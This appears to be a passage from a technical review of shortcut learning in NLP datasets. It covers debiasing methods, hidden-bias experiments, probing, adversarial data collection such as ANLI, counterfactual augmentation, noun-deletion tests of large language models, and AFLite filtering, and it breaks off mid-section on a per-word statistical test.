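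The last stage also guards against removing real evidence. In film reviews, the statistical tests picked out sentiment words, which predict the label because they are part of the task. Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and none passed the last stage. In a manual check of 100 edits to other data, 94 preserved the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns for debiasing. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, from an unusually low 52.4% to 65.0% (± 4.4). This still left it less accurate than the other debiased models described here. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

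*UNMASK* replaces much of the analyst's work, but only for patterns that a short program can detect, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. The edits can also remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate how much a model relies on any one of them. A readable list of patterns is still useful to a group that prefers to collect new data, because the group can use it to decide which counterexamples to ask annotators for.

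## Controlled tasks with a second, hidden bias

A debiased model that does better on HANS may have learned more about inference, or it may have replaced word overlap with another shortcut that HANS doesn't test. Real datasets make this hard to tell because nobody has a complete list of their shortcuts. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six small datasets with shortcuts they chose. Each dataset has a rule that always gives the correct label, a *targeted bias* that the debiasing method is designed to counter, and a *hidden bias* that it isn't.

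### A number task and a language task

Three of the tasks use numbers, which limits the influence of what a model learned about language in pretraining. In the factorisation task, each example has two sequences of ten numbers. The label is positive if the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The researchers create the targeted bias by putting a 1 into some positive examples and a 2 into some negative ones. They create the hidden bias by making the two sequences share the last number in some positive examples and the second-to-last number in some negative ones.

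The other three tasks use sentences. In lexical inference, the premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness", with "illness" replacing "sickness" in the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the two words are synonyms and non-entailment if they are antonyms. The targeted bias is in the verb, with "like" replacing "hate" in some entailment pairs and "love" replacing it in some non-entailment pairs. The hidden bias is an added opening, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences for entailment and different for non-entailment.

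To measure how much a model relies on a biased cue, Ravichander and colleagues use test data in which the rule and the two cues vary independently. They count how often the model predicts the label that the cue suggests. A model that ignores the cue agrees with it half the time, so a score of 0.5 means no reliance, and 1 means the cue decides every prediction. They use a separate unbiased test set, which contains neither cue, to check whether the model can apply the rule.

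### What replaces the targeted bias

On the factorisation task, reweighting cut BERT's reliance on the targeted bias from 0.98 to 0.50, but its reliance on the hidden bias rose from 0.69 to 0.995. Testing only for the targeted bias would have suggested complete success, even though accuracy on unbiased data stayed at chance (49.9%). The debiased model had learned nothing about divisibility and classified almost every example by the matching numbers.

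The table gives reliance on the hidden bias for all six tasks, along with the accuracy of the ordinary model on unbiased data.

| Task | Unbiased accuracy, ordinary (%) | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 94.5 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum of numbers | 83.0 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 49.9 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
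| Lexical inference | 67.6 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 100.0 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.2 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

The greater-number task only requires comparing the first number of each sequence. BERT had learned this rule despite the biases. After reweighting, it relied only slightly more on the hidden bias and kept an unbiased accuracy of 94.0%.

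However, a model that is able to apply a rule can still follow a cue when one is present. In the logical inference task, the premise lists people who are walking down a street, and the hypothesis combines some names with "and" and "or". Ordinary BERT got every unbiased example right, but reweighting raised its reliance on the hidden bias from 0.64 to 0.90.

In all six tasks, reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated reliance on the targeted bias but increased reliance on the hidden one. Product of experts shifted reliance to the hidden bias less on the sum and logical tasks, but its unbiased accuracy on logical inference fell to 93.8%. Confidence regularisation, which keeps training on the biased examples, left more reliance on the targeted bias, up to 0.68 on commonsense inference, and lost nine points of unbiased accuracy on the greater-number task. With this method, reliance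 on the hidden bias fell on three of the six tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently increases" it.

In further tests on lexical inference, reweighting and product of experts worked better against the targeted bias when the training set was larger. Adding wrong labels made the ordinary model and the one trained with confidence regularisation rely more on the targeted bias. It made models trained with the other two methods rely more on the hidden bias.

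### Debiasing without a hidden bias

The researchers also made versions of the tasks that contain only the targeted bias. On the greater-number task, reweighting raised unbiased accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%, and product of experts to 95.2%. But on factorisation and commonsense inference, accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 52.8% with every method. On the remaining three tasks, every method lowered accuracy, by 0.3 to 15.5 points.

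Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can't be expected to help with a task the model is unable to learn. But BERT had only 2,080 training examples for commonsense inference, which may be part of why it couldn't learn that task. More data may help in such cases, even though debiasing can't. Their own results on logical inference suggest how much the amount of data can matter. They counted the bits needed to encode the correct labels using a model that learns from the examples as it goes. Encoding the labels of 476 examples took 477 bits, about one bit per label, which is no better than guessing. With 20,000 training examples, BERT solved the same task almost perfectly.

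### Why the next shortcut takes over

Suppose that half of the training examples carry the targeted cue and half carry the hidden one, independently of each other. In ordinary training, the model soon uses the targeted cue to solve every example that has it. The hidden cue then helps only with the quarter of the dataset that has the hidden cue but lacks the targeted one. Reweighting removes nearly all the influence of examples with the targeted cue. Half of the examples that still count carry the hidden cue, so learning it now solves half of the remaining problem. The real rule would solve all of it, but noticing two equal numbers is much easier than checking sums for divisibility. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this preference for easy solutions to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers tend to shorten words and merge sounds.

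The ordinary model may also have already learned the hidden cue. It follows a 1 or a 2 almost whenever one is present, so its score for the hidden bias would be low on such examples even if it had learned that bias fully. Removing the stronger cue would then expose the weaker one without any new learning.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out this effect for a simple linear classifier. The training data is edited so that some shortcuts no longer carry information about the label. Each remaining feature that is right with probability ρ adds log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to a sum if it suggests the correct label and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. The classifier is right when the sum is positive.

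Suppose that the real evidence is right 80% of the time (a strength of 1.39) and that two shortcuts, A and B, are each right 90% of the time (a strength of 2.20). On an example where the real evidence and A are right and B is wrong, the sum is 1.39 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 1.39, and the classifier answers correctly. After training removes A, the sum is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the answer is wrong. The weight of B hasn't changed, but A no longer cancels it. Where the real evidence is right and both shortcuts are wrong, removing A raises the sum from −3.01 to −0.81, so the answer is still wrong, but by a smaller margin. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of examples, though it can lower accuracy on others.

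Alavi found the same pattern in a network trained to classify bird photographs, with the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts in training raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. These results suggest covering as many shortcuts as possible. In a short test on language, training on all twelve available types of rewritten MNLI examples gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and at most 62.8% when a program selected which types to use.

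### How far the result carries over

A model is more likely to switch completely from one shortcut to another in the artificial tasks, because their cues are nearly perfect where they occur, the training sets are small, and there is only one other shortcut. MNLI has many weaker cues, and BERT learns a good deal of the real task from it. A newer and larger model doesn't remove the problem by itself, since Ravichander and colleagues saw largely the same behaviour when they repeated the language tasks with DeBERTa-large.

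Research on images gives some idea of how much the artificial setting exaggerates. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds next to objects such as fire hydrants or cows. When they resampled the training data to remove the link between the object and the label, unusual backgrounds lowered accuracy by 60 points, up from 15. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of natural photographs, many methods also made at least one shortcut worse, but the largest increase was by a factor of 1.3, compared with 3.9 on the pasted-car images. The comparison isn't exact. ImageNet has no shortcut labels, so they couldn't test the resampling method there, and they retrained only the network's last layer.

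The broadest evidence for language comes from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT models on MNLI, debiasing each against word overlap, hypothesis cues or sentence length, and ran them all on the same tests. The table gives their results for reweighting.

| Test | Ordinary | Against overlap | Against hypothesis cues | Against length |
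|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| MNLI examples where hypothesis wording misleads | 73.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Average of four general datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Training against overlap raised accuracy on HANS but lowered it on both tests for hypothesis cues, as expected if the model had moved from one shortcut to the other. Training against length lowered accuracy on HANS by seven points. These changes are far smaller than those in the artificial tasks, and some may be noise. HANS scores vary between runs, and the set of misleading MNLI examples has only about 370 pairs, so a fall of 3.3 points is 12 answers.

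The average on the four general datasets fell with all three biases, and fell again when Liu and colleagues used product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reported gains of about a point on similar datasets, but they trained on SNLI and tuned the debiasing for each target, which Liu and colleagues did not.

Debiasing also reduces the training signal, sometimes needlessly, so a switch of shortcuts may not be the only cause of these losses. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) found that a biased model could not predict the main model's behaviour on a third to a half of the examples in MNLI and FEVER. Giving these examples less weight wastes them, because the main model was not using the shortcut there.

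Targeting all three biases at once didn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the three weights for each example, accuracy on HANS fell to 54.6%. Training three models, each against one bias, and combining their predictions worked better, reaching 72.5% on HANS and 58.1% on the general datasets. But combining models usually raises accuracy anyway, and the comparison didn't include three ordinary BERTs combined in the same way.

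Few evaluations would detect a model switching from one bias to another. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) measures success on SNLI by how often the main model agrees with one hypothesis-only model. Agreement fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a good result for that bias, because the hypothesis-only model is right 45.8% of the time and a perfect model would agree with it equally often. But a model that had switched to relying on word overlap could get the same score.

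### What stays inside the model

Debiasing can also change a model's predictions without removing the bias from its internal representations. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that sees only the model's representation of a sentence pair. The probe had to tell whether the pair showed a bias, for example whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Their measure is

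compression = bits needed to encode the answers by guessing / bits needed with the probe

Higher compression means the bias is easier to extract. For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. It was between 3.6 and 4.9 for the eight debiased models, although all of them did better on the HANS examples where word overlap is misleading. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4 also made the bias easier to extract.

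Across seven combinations of bias and dataset, the models that resisted the bias better usually encoded it more clearly, but the correlation was negative for negation on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two of the seven debiased models encoded overlap less clearly than ordinary BERT.

Mendelson and Belinkov add that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad. A model may need to recognise high-overlap pairs to treat them with care. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that a probe shows what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. These results are therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the switch in predictions.

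Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, tried to reduce the bias in the representations themselves. Their method uses TinyBERT as the biased model and adds a second term to the ordinary loss, which moves the main model's representations in two ways:

- It pulls each example towards examples with the same label that TinyBERT gets confidently wrong, choosing those least similar to it. These are likely to lack the usual link between cue and label.
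- It pushes each example away from examples with a different label, including the one that looks most similar to TinyBERT. The two probably share a cue, so the main model has to separate them by something else.

On MNLI, compression fell from 3.29 to 2.79 for overlap and from 2.44 to 1.88 for negation, while reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation raised both values. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.3% on HANS and stayed at 84.2% on MNLI. On FEVER's symmetric set, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, again without a loss on the original data.

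This answers part of the objection, since three known biases became harder to extract at once and none grew at the expense of another. But much of the information remained, as the probe still detected overlap 85% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary BERT and 50% for guessing. Lyu and colleagues also looked only for biases that others had already described, so the model may have come to rely more on an undescribed one.

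## Adversarial NLI: collecting new data against a model

A debiased model can still rely on a cue that nobody has described. Collecting new data can help with this, because people can look for a model's weaknesses without knowing what causes them. In adversarial data collection, people write examples for a trained model to label, and they earn a bonus when it gets one wrong.

### Three rounds against stronger models

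*Adversarial NLI* presents the best-known dataset of this kind, usually called ANLI. A writer on Mechanical Turk saw a target label and a short passage as the premise, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The model labelled the hypothesis at once, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explained why the model had probably got it wrong, and two other people labelled the pair. A third person settled disagreements, and the researchers dropped pairs on which people still disagreed.

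After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data so far, and writers tried to fool that model in the next round. In the second and third rounds, the researchers switched at random between several RoBERTa models, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single one.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Training pairs | Hypotheses that became verified errors | Average tries per verified error |
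|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The training set has 162,865 pairs. It includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, and nobody verified these. The development and test sets have 3,200 pairs each and contain only verified model errors.

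Writers needed an average of 5.7 tries and 283 seconds to produce a verified error, or about 50 seconds per hypothesis. At that pace, writing all 169,000 hypotheses would take about 2,300 hours and cost $35,000 at $15 an hour, before bonuses and verification. This rough estimate suggests that an adversarial hypothesis costs about as much to write as an ordinary one. A verified error costs far more because only about one hypothesis in ten produces one.

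### What it did for other test sets

The researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, with and without ANLI. The stress tests in the table are altered MNLI examples, each built around one difficulty. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 24.2 | 48.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 22.4 | 44.4 |
| SNLI | 92.7 | 92.6 |
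| SNLI hard | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Stress test: antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Stress test: negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |

Accuracy on ANLI rose by about 20 to 25 points, but it started low because the test sets contain only examples that BERT or RoBERTa had got wrong. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI barely changed. When the researchers replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with an equal number of ANLI pairs, accuracy on those two datasets still changed by half a point at most.

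The stress tests give clearer evidence that writers taught the model about the weaknesses they happened to attack. RoBERTa gained 18.5 points on numerical reasoning, and the writers had used numbers in 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's. It gained almost nothing on negation and word overlap, the two shortcuts that most debiasing methods target. This comparison doesn't support the paper's description of ANLI as particularly useful for these two tests as well as numerical reasoning.

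ANLI also has its own cues. A model trained only on the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI scored 29% to 33% on ANLI's three test sets, no better than guessing, so the cues from those datasets no longer helped. But a model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. In the second and third rounds, adding the passages to the model's input raised the score by less than two points. The researchers attributed this small gain to the difficulty of the test sets, since RoBERTa trained only on ANLI still reached 86.3% on MNLI.

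### A randomised trial for question answering

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) used a randomised trial to test whether adversarial writing itself helps. Workers were randomly assigned to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each. Workers were paid 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

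The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT. The other two had the same number of questions for each passage, with one set drawn at random from the same adversarial group and the other from the ordinary group. The table averages the published exact-match scores over twelve datasets from other sources and over three adversarial test sets from earlier research.

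| Training questions | BERT, twelve datasets | RoBERTa, twelve datasets | RoBERTa, three adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, successful only | 23.4 | 38.0 | 32.8 |
| Adversarial, random choice | 30.2 | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 43.9 | 24.3 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa answer other adversarial questions but made both models worse on most other data. The successful questions, which are the expensive ones, did the most harm. Adding them to 23,100 existing questions lowered RoBERTa's average on the twelve datasets from 46.6% to 42.2%, while adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

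The likely reason is that writers avoid whatever the model can already do. Of 1,130 ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the same number of questions that fooled BERT. Questions that required numerical reasoning were more common in the adversarial data. The clearest exception to the overall result was DROP, a dataset that other researchers had also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on the successful questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones, which matches ANLI's large gain on numerical reasoning.

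### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round gives writers one set of weaknesses to attack. If the model improves after each round, they have to keep finding new ones, and the data may eventually cover most of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on a small scale, with ten passages and twenty rounds. One group of writers had no model, one faced the same model throughout, and one faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day. Each group wrote 550 new hypotheses per round, and the only labels were entailment and contradiction.

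For the test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off. After twenty rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% with data collected against the retrained model, making 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The same data also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8%, compared with 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 83.1% with ordinary data. Labels were harder to predict from the adversarial hypotheses alone. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on them and 75.4% on the ordinary ones.

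This is the best evidence that adversarial collection can produce better training data, because the test was not adversarial. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value in the long run, since adding ordinary data soon stops helping.

However, the model had trained on about 700 examples for every passage in the test. On HANS and MNLI's mismatched test set, where the passages were new, no method did noticeably better than the others or than the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new data. Many rounds taught RoBERTa to draw more kinds of inference from ten familiar texts, but this did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It is unknown whether it would carry over with thousands of passages, and twenty rounds on that scale would be a large project.

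### Changing the writing task instead

Writers can also produce less predictable data without a model, if the task discourages their usual habits. Bowman and colleagues tested four such procedures. All four reduced the cues, but the resulting data transferred less well than data collected with the standard procedure. The number of cues had little to do with this difference.

Annotators read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, edited a copy of the premise, edited a similar sentence from elsewhere, or wrote a sentence that was true of one premise but not another. The table leaves out the last procedure, which produced no neutral examples. Each training set had 8,500 pairs. The GLUE diagnostic column shows a correlation multiplied by 100. The last column shows RoBERTa's average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, after further training on each task.

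| Procedure | Hypothesis-only accuracy | GLUE diagnostic | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, empty box | 57.9 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| Whole paragraph | 48.3 | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4 | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 33.9 | 70.3 |

The data with the most cues gave the best results in both of the other columns. The GLUE diagnostic result is especially informative because experts built that set to test reasoning, and it is out-of-domain for all four training sets. Bowman and colleagues suspect that an empty box lets writers be inventive, and call the artefacts "a tolerable side-effect of that creativity". RoBERTa averaged 67.3 on SuperGLUE without any NLI training, so even the least successful procedure produced useful data.

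They also compared 8,500 pairs from MNLI with 8,500 from ANLI, and MNLI did better on both SuperGLUE (71.0 to 70.5) and the GLUE diagnostic set (44.6 to 39.8). But this is weak evidence against adversarial data, because they drew the ANLI sample from a version that includes all of SNLI and MNLI, so only about one pair in seven was written adversarially.

### Revising examples by hand

A more direct way to break a cue is to change an example's label while changing as little else as possible. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to do this for SNLI pairs and film reviews. For an SNLI premise describing an older man with glasses, a worker changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses", a contradiction, to "The man wears glasses", an entailment.

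For each SNLI pair, workers revised the hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, and then did the same for the premise. Every original hypothesis therefore appeared with all three labels, depending on the premise, so its wording alone no longer predicted the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original and revised pairs scored 44.0% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

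The workers received 65 cents per revision, about twice what Vania and colleagues paid for a new hypothesis, and 15 cents per verification. The whole study cost $10,778. On pairs with revised premises, BERT scored 64.6% after training on the 8,300 original and revised pairs. It scored 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 54.3% after training on 500,000. On the original SNLI test set, it scored 73.5% after training on the original and revised pairs, compared with 77.8% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

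Testing on pairs revised in the same way as the training data favours a model trained on such pairs. For data from elsewhere, the study reports results only on sentiment, which means classifying text as positive or negative. BERT trained on a mix of original and revised film reviews beat BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all original, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) also found that training on revised examples improved results on out-of-domain data, with mixed results in-domain.

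The benefit did not extend to NLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa on the revised SNLI data and on equally large samples of ordinary SNLI, and found that the revised data gave no advantage on MNLI. Adding the revised pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding ordinary pairs would have. On the negation stress test, RoBERTa did worse with the revised pairs than with the originals alone. The revised set contained only 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as ordinary data of the same size, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

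Two papers used simple linear models to explain these mixed results. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that adding noise to irrelevant features should improve a classifier's relative performance on new domains, while adding it to relevant features should harm performance everywhere. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that revision can make relevant features look irrelevant. A feature that the worker leaves unchanged appears once with each label, so a linear classifier learns to give it no weight. The classifier therefore ignores spurious cues, but also real evidence that the worker happened not to edit. For example, if workers always change "eating" to "drinking", the classifier learns to compare verbs and misses a mismatch in number,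 such as "three children" in the hypothesis when the premise has two.

Joshi and He found the same problem in real data. They sorted the SNLI revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. After training on revisions that only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other revisions of that type, but 67.8% on those that changed a word and 55.0% on those that changed a negation. After training on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, it scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same three types. With the amount of data fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of revision. The revised NLI data also strengthened two known biases, word overlap and negation, because workers have habits when they edit as well as when they write.

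Sentiment may be an easier case because opinion words provide much of the evidence for the label, and workers have to edit many of them to change the sentiment of a whole review. In NLI, a worker can flip the label by changing a single word, which leaves most of the evidence unchanged.

### Does ANLI have fewer cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared ANLI with MNLI by deleting words that people need. With all the nouns gone, a human reader finds many pairs difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still does well must be using something else. They measure the share of above-chance performance that remains:

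R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where s_clean is accuracy on the full text, s_pert is accuracy on the altered text and c is accuracy from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns. Guessing gives 33.3%, so R = 100 · 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

Many language models give nearly the same answer for every example when the text is damaged, so their answers need to be corrected first. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same label for 87% of MNLI pairs. If a model's answer scores are available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each label's average score before picking the highest. This raises DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49.

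The table gives R without nouns for RoBERTa and eight large language models. The last two columns show results on new examples written for the study.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
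| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models show that size makes little difference.

Shortcuts would explain this gap, but so would memorisation. MNLI is old and widely copied, and a model that saw its examples in pretraining might recognise them even without nouns. Memorisation would require more overlap with MNLI than with ANLI, but OLMo's public pretraining data contained text from only 21% of the premises in MNLI, compared with 72% of those in ANLI's first round. Examples whose premises appeared in the pretraining data were also no more robust than the rest.

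The new examples are a stronger test, since no model could have seen them. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the comparison wrote hypotheses in two styles, one imitating MNLI and one avoiding its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the pairs to which every volunteer gave that label. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues. Another 52 examples match a sentence from a new Wikipedia article with its later revision, bringing the total to 368.

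All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). A reliance on small cue words explains both results, neither of which memorisation can explain.

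ANLI therefore has fewer of MNLI's cues, but this probably only partly explains the low scores. The models kept 37% to 57% of their performance on new pairs without known cues, well above their results on ANLI. ANLI's passages are longer and harder, and its hypotheses often depend on names and dates, so deleting nouns may remove more of the evidence.

Models don't always need ANLI's passages either. When the researchers removed the premise, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer kept 32% to 37% of their performance on ANLI, compared with 17% to 29% on MNLI. Most of ANLI's passages come from Wikipedia, so the models may have already learned whether some of the hypotheses are true. Similarly, five models kept 64% to 89% of their performance on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, when given no evidence.

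Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception in the table. It kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI, and with the full text it was more accurate on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI (71.8%). Reasoning may help a model reconstruct what is missing, but this result comes from one model and 400 examples per task, and it isn't corrected for favouring one label. The model also kept more on the MNLI-style pairs than on those without cues, so it still uses the shortcut to some extent.

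### What the money buys

ANLI has succeeded most clearly as a test. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored about 91% on MNLI and 33% on ANLI, a gap that MNLI alone could not have revealed. The 3,200 test pairs are about a fifth of all the verified errors, so by the estimate above, writing them cost roughly $7,000. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, then labelled all three development sets by hand with the types of inference each example requires, so that other groups can see what kind of example a model gets wrong.

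Such a test contains only examples that a model got wrong, so a low score doesn't mean that a model fails as often in ordinary use. The test is also biased against the models that writers tried to fool. After training on ANLI, RoBERTa, the target in the third round, scored 44.4% on that round and BERT scored up to 46.1%, although RoBERTa was about five points better on MNLI.

Adversarial examples are worth buying as training data when a group knows which texts or skills it needs, such as reasoning with numbers or drawing inferences from a fixed set of documents. For unfamiliar text in general, ordinary examples worked as well or better in these experiments and often cost less. A group that pays for an adversarial test set also gets some training data, because about nine in ten of the hypotheses that ANLI's writers produced were unsuitable for the test set and went into the training set.

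## Repairing a dataset by filtering and generation

In adversarial collection and revision by hand, people write or edit every new example. A program can do some of this work by deleting biased examples from an existing dataset, generating new ones, or both. The training method stays the same, as it does with newly collected data, and each example costs much less.

### Deleting what a simple classifier can predict

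Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter called AFLite, which needs no description of the bias. It works in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the dataset, set that tenth aside, and use the trained network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it label the other.
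3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and repeat, until few examples score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

A linear classifier can label an unseen example correctly only by using patterns that recur across the dataset, so an example it nearly always labels correctly probably follows such a pattern.

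AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy after this filtering on the HANS examples where each shortcut gives the wrong answer (in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs).

| Training data | Pairs | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 21.7 ± 7.1 |
| Random sample | 182,000 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
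| AFLite | 182,000 | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

Training on the filtered data gave scores on these test examples 25 to 38 points higher than training on a random sample of the same size, and also higher than training on the full dataset. But the correct answer to all of these examples is "non-entailment", so a model would also improve just by predicting entailment less often. On seven other groups of test examples, covering skills such as logic and resistance to spelling errors, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on the full dataset.

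AFLite also deletes examples that are easy because of real evidence rather than cues, since RoBERTa's representations contain both. A stricter version of the filter left 92,000 training pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original SNLI to 62.6% on the filtered version, but human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Some of the remaining examples probably have doubtful labels. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that removing easy examples may be a limitation.

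### A test for every word

AFLite does not produce a list of the patterns it removes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that can be applied to each word separately:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n )

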